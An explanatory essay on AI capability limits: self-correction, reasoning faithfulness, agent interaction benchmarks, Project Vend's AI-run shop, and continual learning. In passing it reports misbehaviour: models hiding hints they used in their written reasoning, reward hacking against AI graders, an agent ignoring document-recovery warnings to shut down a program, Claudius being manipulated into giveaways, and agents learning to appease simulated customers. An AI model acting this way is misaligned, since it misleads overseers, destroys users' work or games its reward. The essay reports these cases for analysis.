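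So the "aha moment" is poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates reflection. But counting one word can't measure how much a model checks its steps, because it can check them without saying so.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, judged models by the problems they solved instead of the words they used. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the version trained further with reinforcement learning solves A on 90% and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained version averages 45% and the pretrained model 6%. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained version still solves only A. Yue and colleagues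 found this crossover on every maths benchmark they tried. With 128 attempts, one pretrained model solved about 9% more of a set of maths problems than its trained version did. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by making simple skills reliable enough to combine. If a solution needs five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds on 0.2% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds on 59%. But the weaker model has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, and someone who saw it succeed would conclude that it already had the ability. The two sides disagree partly about what to call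 the same improvement. For ordinary work, reliability is what matters, because there is only one attempt.

How far this kind of training can go still depends on which side of the dispute is right. If it only makes the pretrained model's existing abilities more reliable, progress will stop at tasks the pretrained model already gets right on rare occasions. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reported in February 2026 that several AI researchers disagreed with this view. Older models essentially never succeeded at software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however much time they had to think, but models trained with reinforcement learning can now often do tasks that take people hours.

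### Blind to their own mistakes

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by planting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model explains that it's 2. In the other, the mistake begins the model's own reply, and the model often stops without correcting it.

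Tsui measured this blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on users' errors. A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, so these models often failed to correct their own errors even though they had the knowledge to do so.

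Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 recovered from 57% of its planted errors, and from 90% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 recovered from 91% unaided, and reasoning models generally had small blind spots or none. Tsui thinks the difference comes from the training examples. People leave their false starts out of finished answers, so most collections of example answers contain hardly any corrections, while those written by reasoning models contain many.

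Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors in models' reasoning but reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that even models without long-reasoning training often corrected the errors. Both studies indicate that ordinary models have this ability, but they differ on how often the models use it.

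Planted errors exaggerate the problem in one respect. When Tsui showed models the errors they had made naturally, as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have been unable to recognize the rest. Unlike the 2023 experiments, the test also includes only cases that contain a mistake, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would do very well, and the test wouldn't show it ruining good answers.

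Kou and colleagues therefore ran their models on correct and incorrect versions of the same steps, and counted how often the models wrongly flagged correct steps as well as how often they caught errors. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at telling the two apart, but it also flagged steps as wrong more readily. Part of the apparent improvement in judgment is therefore a greater tendency to doubt, which takes extra time. DeepSeek admits that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions.

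Models have become much better since 2023 at catching their own mistakes in mathematics, and part of the improvement came from activating an ability they already had. This is good news for anyone hoping for fast progress, because it suggests that no new idea was needed. But activating the same ability again won't produce a second improvement of the same size.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

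All this evidence relies on text that a model writes before its answer, and that text may not describe how the model reached the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

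Reasoning models leave out some of what influenced their answers too. Also in 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at the cases where a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Kou and colleagues cite further studies in which models mostly confirmed their first answer when they "reflected" on it, and in which suppressing words like "wait" barely reduced trained models' performance. But they also cite a study in which such reflection appeared in the text at points where the model's internal estimate of the answer was shifting.

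The objection is right about explanation, but it goes too far if it treats the text as having no effect on the answer. Adding one word to a reply changed whether Tsui's models recovered from a mistake, so the text is part of the process that produces the answer. It is only part, because Tsui also found an internal pattern that differed according to whether the mistake came from the user or the model. Shifting the model's activity along that pattern, without changing the input, made two small models correct themselves more often. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly reports that adjusting a model's internal states can increase or decrease self-reflection. That the text is only part of the process matters a great deal to a supervisor who reads the reasoning to find out why the helper did something, but it hardly matters for a forecast about finished work, where the mistake only has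 to be fixed, whatever the model wrote about it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report on its internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. When it did so before writing anything related to the concept, it can't have worked out the answer by rereading its own words.

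In another test, Lindsey put an odd word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on that internal activity, and changing the activity could make the answer wrong. These results suggest a narrow and unreliable form of self-knowledge. A model that notices an odd internal state only one time in five can't be relied on to report what is happening inside it.

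### From proofs to dinner plans

Most ordinary work has no answer key. Suppose Ana asks an agent to arrange a trip to her cousin's wedding. A program can check that the train arrives before the ceremony and that the total is within budget, but not whether her mother will cope with two train changes and a night in a noisy hotel. How soon general AI arrives depends heavily on whether a model that learned to check its own work in mathematics and code will also check for problems like these.

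At the start of 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training models to reason about maths, logic and code would make them better at other tasks too, partly because training them to follow instructions on a limited range of requests had carried over remarkably well to others. According to 80,000 Hours, that hope faded during the year. Reasoning models became much better at maths, logic and code, but they couldn't book a flight or organise a successful event on their own. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened his timeline because it had "basically ruled out" one route to very fast progress. When agents did improve around the turn of the year, 80,000 Hours attributed it to Anthropic training them specifically on those tasks.

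*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores from before and after each stage of training. These include scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which another AI model judges the answers to open-ended requests.

| Point in training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After it | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Before the final stage, which added rewards for helpfulness | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
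| After it | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Learning to reason raised the maths score by 15 points, and DeepSeek's scores for coding and science questions rose too. One of the two open-ended scores rose by about 6 points, while the other fell by about 4. Both rose sharply in the final stage, when DeepSeek rewarded open-ended answers directly. Those final gains are weaker evidence of improvement, though, because DeepSeek had trained the reward model on comparisons written in ArenaHard's format.

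There is some evidence on the other side. Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections in it, over 98% of them from outside mathematics, and its blind spot on mathematical tests fell by 76%. The habit of checking carried over to a new subject, but mathematics has right answers, so it may not carry over to subjects without them.

These findings fit together if checking has two parts, a habit of stopping to look and a standard to compare the work with. The habit seems to carry over to new tasks fairly easily, but the standard often doesn't, because a model can't learn from correct proofs what a tired 70-year-old will put up with on a Saturday night. It can learn some standards in pretraining, such as what makes a hotel bad, because people have written a great deal about them. Others depend on local facts, like the sticky drawer, which the agent has to ask about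 or discover.

### Rewards without an answer key

The advance that would do most to settle this question is a reward for open-ended work that stays reliable even under extensive training. Developers already use one AI model to grade another, but this can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing better work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this problem, and its final training stage limited rewards from AI graders to the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The paper calls large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable grader an open challenge.

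Researchers are trying several ways around this problem. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a grader to think critically about whether an answer is correct, and claims that this works more widely than checkable rewards. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning instead of comparing answers with a key. That might strengthen a model's habit of checking its work, but well-organised reasoning can still lead to a bad choice.

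A convincing test would compare two copies of one model, one trained only on maths and code and the other also trained against the new grader. Both would review travel plans, letters and business reports, half of them with planted mistakes. Experts who had no part in the training would count the mistakes each copy caught and its false alarms. If the copy trained only on maths and code improved nearly as much on letters as on proofs, the skill of checking would transfer between fields, and one training effort could improve many kinds of work. If only the other copy improved, developers would have to supply standards for each field. If a copy scored well with its grader but poorly with the experts, that would point to a conceptual gap.

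Nobody has published a test this clean, and the results from real work are mixed. In METR's latest tests, models did worse on work that a program can't easily grade. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance jobs that have no answer key, rose steeply within about a year. We can't tell from the score whether checking skills carried over to these jobs or developers trained models on more kinds of work.

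The field-by-field route looks more likely on this evidence. It is mostly engineering, because developers can break much ordinary work into parts that a program can check and pay experts to grade samples of the rest. It is slower than automatic carry-over between fields would have been, and it will probably reach well-paid, common work first. It works worst where it takes years to tell good judgment from bad, as in raising a child or choosing which line of research to fund, because a grader has very little to learn from in those cases.

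## Judging interaction with people and software

An agent might check its own work perfectly and still ruin Ana's trip to the wedding, because Ana knows things it doesn't, changes her mind and sometimes replies late. A question such as "Which trains run on Saturday?" stays the same while a model works on it, and Ana can ignore a bad answer. Booking the trip is harder because Ana states her goal incompletely, she and the rail company both act while the agent is working, the timing of each action matters, and some actions can't be undone.

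### Rebooking a cancelled train

Suppose the rail company cancels the train that Ana and her mother were going to take.

1. The agent searches for other trains. Searching commits nobody to anything, so it should act at once.
2. It finds two. One leaves at 6:40 and costs $95 with no refund. The other is cheaper but arrives ten minutes before the ceremony. Only Ana knows whether her mother would put up with the early start, so the agent should ask.
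3. Ana answers, "The early one, I think. Let me check with Mum." She has named a train without agreeing to buy a ticket, so the agent should wait.
4. Ana writes that her mother agrees, and the agent starts filling in the payment form. Before it finishes, another message arrives: "Actually, is there a coach?" The agent should stop, although its last instruction was to buy. It should also keep looking only for arrivals before the ceremony, because Ana has changed the vehicle and not the wedding.
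5. No coach arrives in time, and Ana says to book the train after all. The agent checks that the price is still $95, pays, and looks for the confirmation email, since clicking "pay" doesn't prove that the payment went through.

The right move at step 3 depends on whether the agent can undo the purchase. If there is a 20% chance that Ana's mother refuses, buying a nonrefundable ticket immediately wastes $19 on average. If waiting ten minutes brings a 5% chance that the fare rises by $40, waiting costs $2 on average. If the ticket is refundable, the agent should buy it first and let Ana check afterwards.

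### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much harder a task becomes when the user reveals it gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of coding, mathematics, summarising and similar work, and split each into single facts. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A small language model played the user. It first asked only how long Jay would take to get ready for his snowball fight, then revealed at most one more fact per message. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting, but a model that answers before it learns about the melting will give three.

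Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score fell from about 90% when instructions were given all at once to 65% when they were given gradually. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but their results became much less consistent, with good and bad runs on the same instruction typically differing by 50 points. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated just as much as the others, so the training that taught models to backtrack in mathematics hadn't taught them to do so in conversation. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

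Laban and Hayashi tried several ways of presenting the same facts to GPT-4o on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0% |
| Split into facts, but listed in one message | 90.9% |
| One fact per message | 59.1% |
| One fact per message, repeating all earlier facts each time | 65.3% |
| One fact per message, with all facts repeated at the end | 76.6% |

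In the second and last rows, the model ends up with a full list of facts in a single message, but it scores 14 points lower if a conversation came before the list. That conversation contains the model's own premature answers, and Laban and Hayashi found that models relied on these too heavily. An engineering fix could avoid much of the damage. A harness could collect the facts and give them to a fresh copy of the model, though it would still have to detect when it had all of them.

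Giving one fact per message is an artificial way to talk, but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI claims that Astra keeps track of both, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. Those are the right behaviours for Ana's trip, but the announcement gives no score for them.

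### When the customer has to press the button

Customer service adds another difficulty, because an agent has to follow company rules as well as the customer's wishes. The best-known test of this is τ-bench, released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each written to have only one correct outcome under the company's policy. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks when the test came out.

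A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer act. Suppose Ana's phone has no signal. The phone company's agent can see her account but not her screen, and only Ana can turn off flight mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) describes such cases with a standard mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. If the situation is *s*, the agent does *a* and the customer does *b*, the next situation *s′* has probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*). The agent and the customer each see only part of *s*. The agent therefore has to predict Ana's action to predict the result of its own, and it can influence hers only by talking to her.

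*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a program scores each run partly by comparing the final database with the expected one, for example by checking that an order is marked as refunded. Success can therefore serve as a reward that a program can check, but an agent can pass even after a conversation that would have driven a real customer away.

Barres and Dong also let agents do the telecom tasks without a customer, controlling everything themselves. The agents did significantly better, so some of their failures came from guiding the customer rather than working out the repair. No model scored above 49% on the telecom tasks in June 2025, but two months later GPT-5 scored 97%, according to OpenAI. Such a fast rise on a test with checkable results suggests that the obstacle was an engineering shortfall, at least for customers who cooperate and problems that fit a template.

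### A desktop that changes during the job

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests agents on 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. New messages arrive during some jobs, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. At launch in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs at a cost of about $72 per attempt. With partial credit for each checkpoint the final result satisfied (jobs have 27 on average), its average score was 54.8% across all jobs and 43% on those it didn't fully complete.

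Several failures match steps in Ana's case. In a purchasing job, agents kept using an old rule after a new chat message overrode it while they were busy with another request. In a visa-related application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form when they should have asked for the missing financial evidence. One agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents so that it could continue the job. No model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists recovery from basic errors in long workflows as difficult for leading systems.

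However, the 20.6% score mostly reflects skills other than interaction. Only ten jobs change while the agent works, six require it to ask the user something, and six involve a screen that keeps moving. Together these make up at most about a fifth of the test. The rest is hard for other reasons, such as exact drawing or keeping track of many items. Jobs that people find quick were often hard for agents, so time horizons from software work are only a partial guide here.

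In September OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score isn't comparable with the completion rate reported three months earlier, which was less than a third as high, because OpenAI used a later version of the test, left out the jobs that need internet access, and counted partial credit. With partial credit, an agent could score 72.6% by getting that share of every job right without finishing any of them. The fairest comparison is within OpenAI's table, where the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. Astra's larger gain was in speed. It took roughly 40 minutes per job in simulated timings, compared with 75 for Sol.

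### A shop in the lunchroom

Benchmarks end after one job, and the customers in them have no reason to cheat. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of a much longer trial, in which a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a workplace chat service. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, filled the fridge.

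The first phase lasted about a month in early 2025, and the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic thought that better instructions and business tools would fix most of these problems.

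In the second phase, weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, constant access to the cost of each item, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It credits much of the improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. But several things changed at once, and customers had begun to tire of haggling, so the trial can't show how much each fix contributed.

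Adding a manager didn't work nearly as well. The manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. This resembles the earlier finding that copies of a model gain little from criticising each other's mathematics.

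Claudius also remained easy to trick. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. After staff made another suggestion, it announced that a man named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone mentioned that a 1958 law forbids such deals. When Anthropic let outsiders try, Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

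That store is Andon Labs' next experiment. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that a Claude-based agent called Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

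The store had lost about $13,000 early on, according to Bloomberg as cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and was still losing money in September. The loss is weak evidence about the agent, because new shops often lose money and this one pays $7,500 a month in rent. The forgotten shift and forgotten policy are better evidence, since a competent human manager would rarely make both mistakes.

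### Listening while speaking

People in conversation usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. Preparing even a single word takes roughly three times as long, so listeners must predict how a sentence will end and start planning their reply before the speaker has finished.

A common design for voice agents can't do this. In the version that *MM-tau-p²* (2026) uses to test customer-service agents, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Such a system needs a rule for deciding when the customer has finished, typically a set length of silence. Suppose the limit is 0.7 seconds. If Ana says "I have to leave on Saturday", thinks for a second and adds "no, Friday", the agent is already looking up Saturday trains. Raising the limit to 1.5 seconds would fix this but delay every reply. No single limit works well, because people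 often pause longer mid-sentence than between turns. The text also omits Ana's tone of voice, which may show that she means the opposite when she says "fine".

*Full-duplex* systems listen while they speak. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, takes in the latest slice of the user's speech every 80 milliseconds and produces the next slice of its own, which may be silence. It learns from recordings of conversations, rather than following rules about turns, when to start speaking, when a murmured "mm-hm" is only encouragement, and when to stop because the other person has cut in. Kyutai reported a delay of about a fifth of a second, close to the gap between turns in human conversation.

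Eighty milliseconds is too short to plan a journey, so a fast speech model may need a slower model to search for trains. Both models must also keep track of what Ana has heard. If she interrupts a list of three trains after the first and says "yes, that one", the agent must record that she did not hear the other two.

Agents that use screens have a similar timing problem. In one OSWorld 2.0 job, an advertisement drifts across a booking site, and agents click where its close button used to be because they work from screenshots and the test software pauses for three seconds after every action. A system that watched the screen continuously could close the advertisement easily, so better interfaces should remove this obstacle without a new theory of conversation.

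### Can a model stand in for the customer?

Nearly all of these tests use simulated people, mainly because real ones are expensive. The 200,000 conversations in Laban and Hayashi's experiment cost about $5,000, or 2.5 cents each. At $15 an hour and ten minutes per conversation, human participants would have cost $500,000. Reinforcement learning can need even more conversations, so *MUA-RL* includes a simulated user in training.

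Researchers check their simulators. Laban and Hayashi read several hundred conversations and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%. Barres and Dong limit their simulated customer's actions to what its tools and information in the task allow. These checks establish that the simulator follows its script, but not that real people would behave the same way.

Simulated users clearly differ from real ones in some ways. Laban and Hayashi's simulated users always had all the necessary facts, eventually revealed them and rarely strayed from the subject, so the researchers think real conversations go worse than their results suggest. Project Vend supports this view, because its customers came up with the onion contract and the false election, which a test designer would have had to imagine before scripting them. This is another instance of the qualification problem, with customers inventing the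 exceptions.

Evaluations are also weaker when one model fills several roles. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a run on OSWorld 2.0 in which the same model was the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. If that model misreads an ambiguous request, the simulated user may accept the misreading and the evaluator may approve it. In OSWorld 2.0's own experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the user and judged some results while also being tested as an agent. The effect on those scores is probably small, since model-based judgments made up only 11.5% of the score.

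Failure with a patient, honest, well-informed simulated customer is good evidence that an agent has a real weakness, but success with that customer is much weaker evidence that the agent could serve the public. Training with simulated customers is riskier than testing with them, because the agent can learn whatever works on the simulator. If every simulated customer accepts an apology in place of a refund, the agent will learn to apologise. Developers could measure the problem by giving the same agents the same tasks with simulated and real customers, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order and fail in the same conversations.

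### Does the agent need a model of other minds?

Building an agent that can do most of what Ana's has to do seems to be an engineering problem. τ²-bench shows that agents can carry out a clear request while a customer does part of the work. Waiting and stopping depend largely on the harness, which can interrupt an agent when a message arrives and hold any payment until the agent has read the message.

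Models need better training in asking questions. When a model trains on mathematics problems that include all the necessary facts, it gets no reward for asking, so it always scores better by guessing. Training could instead use a simulated customer who withholds some facts, gives 1 point for the right booking and deducts 0.05 points for each question. The model would then score higher on average by asking whenever the answer would raise its chance of success by more than five percentage points. Developers already know how to build such training, but they must choose the deduction carefully because real customers differ in how many questions they will tolerate.

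Today's AI may lack a good model of other minds, meaning a way to track what each person knows, wants and is trying to achieve. Astra is good at working out unfamiliar games, scoring 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But people, unlike these games, can invent new tricks when an AI gets better at dealing with them. Once Claudius became harder to talk into discounts, Anthropic's employees moved on to other schemes.

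Anthropic has a simpler explanation for Claudius's gullibility. It suspects that training to be helpful made the models behave like a friend who wants to be nice. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could show a fresh copy of the model the conversation about the vote and ask whether the employee was trying to trick the shopkeeper. If the copy usually spots the trick, the model understands people well enough but fails to use that understanding when serving them, much as models miss errors in their own reasoning that they would catch in a user's. Different training should then fix the problem. If the copy is fooled too, and larger models are fooled just as often, a conceptual gap becomes much more likely.

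For ordinary work, the engineering explanation seems more likely. Most customers aren't trying to take over the business. People fall for scams too, and businesses reduce the damage with spending limits, required evidence and a second signature. These rules also work for software, as long as the second signature doesn't come from the same model. They help less in jobs that depend mostly on understanding people, such as mediating a divorce or persuading a frightened patient to accept treatment, because an agent can't learn from a checklist what the other person has left unsaid.

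## Judging whether a system learns on the job

*Learning on the job*, also called continual learning, means lasting improvement from experience that a system gains after it starts work. By her fifth Tuesday cooking with Ana, a human helper knows which cupboard "that one" means and opens the sticky drawer without thinking, because each evening has left lasting changes in her brain. A model with fixed weights starts its fiftieth Tuesday with the same weights as its first, so anything it gained on the previous 49 has to reach it through the text and images that the harness supplies.

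### Teaching the saxophone by letter

In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel said he had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, but the models never got better.

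He compared the way people instruct models to a saxophone class in which the teacher sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play a Charlie Parker solo. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however much the teacher improves the notes.

Patel thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, because models could do many separate tasks but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, just by collecting data on each one. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

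The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that something else was holding models back on most useful tasks. He said that at software, for example, they did worse than a person with three hours to spend, usually because they were bad agents or got confused. Later results support him on this point, because agents improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index without having worked for the clients before. But those jobs end on delivery, so the index can't test Patel's argument, which is about whether an agent would do a client's tenth job better than the first.

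### Long contexts and written notes

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole history in the model's context. This works well within a session. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once its context included one he had rewritten. That improvement was lost when he started the next session.

A long context preserves the exact words until it fills up. If Ana and her helper exchange 10,000 words every Tuesday, a year of talk comes to 520,000 words, which the largest contexts can just about hold. A year of video is far too long to fit. Even when the material fits, a model may not be able to use it. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) had small language models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little text online, from material in the context. A model could translate from either language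 into English when it studied that language alone, but when it studied both in sequence, its scores dropped almost to what they were without the material.

Notes take up less room than the full context. The harness can have the model summarise its work, then clear the context and continue from the summary. It can also save a file for next week. The file might record that the lentils are in the left-hand cupboard, and Ana can read and correct it, which she can't do with the model's weights.

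A note leaves out whatever its writer didn't think to include. Patel saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo a hard-won improvement because a summary had omitted the reason for it. These losses accumulate when each summary builds on the previous one. If each keeps 95% of the details that matter, only 36% survive after 20 summaries, or ten hours of work at one summary every half hour.

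An agent also has to consult its notes at the right moment. The shop manager Luna failed to do this with its own lateness policy. Stored notes create a privacy risk too. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, cites attacks that extract private data from an agent's memory and argues that a memory without rules about what it may keep is "uncontrolled persistence".

### Why new training erases old skills

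Developers can also put experience into a model's weights by retraining it on records of its work. One author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, told Patel in reply that developers could do this every week and eventually every day, and gave even odds that the problem would be solved by the end of 2028. Retraining can capture patterns that nobody knows how to write down, and the result takes up no context. But new experience doesn't reach the weights until the next round of training, which may also erase something the model already knew. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

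A toy model with two weights shows how it happens. The model's pulling force is the first weight for any drawer, plus the second if the drawer is wooden. Both weights start at 1, so it pulls Ana's wooden drawer with 2 units of force, which is correct. It then moves to a kitchen with metal drawers that need 3 units. Training there raises the first weight to 3 but leaves the second at 1, since there are no wooden drawers. Back at Ana's, the model pulls with 4 units, twice the correct force.

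Weights of 3 and −1 would have suited both kitchens. Training on both kinds of drawer together would have found them, but training only on the new kind did nothing to preserve the old result. Large models have the same problem because each of their billions of weights contributes to many skills. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, which requires storage and extra computation. They can also penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, a method called elastic weight consolidation. *RADE* recommends updating weights less often than notes and testing old skills before and after each update.

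O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how well a small open model retained earlier facts as it learned new ones. They taught it 20 invented facts in a row, training it each time only on the newest one. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required the model to use the facts, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. When the researchers taught each fact by repeating it in two fixed formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after learning all 20. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%.

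They then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, and varied the two stages separately. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| How they taught the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| With varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

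Whether the model remembered the first fact depended on how it learned everything afterwards, not on how well it was taught that fact. A developer therefore can't make a lesson permanent when first teaching it.

Even 46% is poor after only 20 facts, since a new helper would learn more than that on the first evening. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient marking. O'Neill and colleagues also forced successive updates to use separate directions in weight space, which should reduce interference, but this made little difference.

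The forgetting was only partial. When a model trained by repetition now failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's own sentence remained. Some of the information had survived in a form the model couldn't use, so better training methods might recover it. These were small models, and larger ones may forget less.

### Fast and slow memory

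Updating the weights during use would avoid the wait for retraining. In *test-time training*, a system trains briefly on the few examples it is given and then answers. This is relatively safe for a single puzzle because the developer can discard the new weights afterwards, but a system learning on the job would have to keep what it learns, as an employee does. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that lasting updates of this kind bring back forgetting and can make a model unstable when conditions change. It lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

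Behrouz and colleagues, mostly at Google, propose a model whose parts learn at different speeds. An ordinary transformer has only two speeds. Its attention mechanism takes in each new word immediately but keeps nothing when the context ends, and the weights that store its general knowledge never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds a series of memory blocks between these extremes, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, call a continuum memory system. If one block updates its weights every 500 words and another every 5,000, the first updates ten times as often. In Ana's kitchen, a fast block might store that she is in a hurry tonight, while a slow one gradually stores that she dislikes salt. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and partly restore it.

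In the test of learning two languages in sequence, Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned them separately. Fewer levels gave worse results, which is encouraging because it suggests that the memory design was responsible. But the developers ran the tests themselves, the models had at most 8 billion weights, and learning two languages is a much smaller task than working in an office for six months. In other tests, versions of Hope that replaced attention entirely were still worse than an ordinary transformer at recalling details from text they had just read.

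### How much experience does it take?

*Sample efficiency*, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is a separate problem from forgetting. A system that never forgot anything could still be very bad at its job if it needed a thousand repetitions to learn each lesson. Ana corrects the seasoning about once a week, so a thousand corrections would take 19 years.

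Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. A large model may train on 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times as many. This ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the model also learns chemistry, law and dozens of other languages, and because the child can see and touch the things people are talking about.

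Many people object that a child has a head start from evolution. Psychologists have proposed that people have *core knowledge*, such as that objects still exist when out of sight and that some things act with a purpose. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

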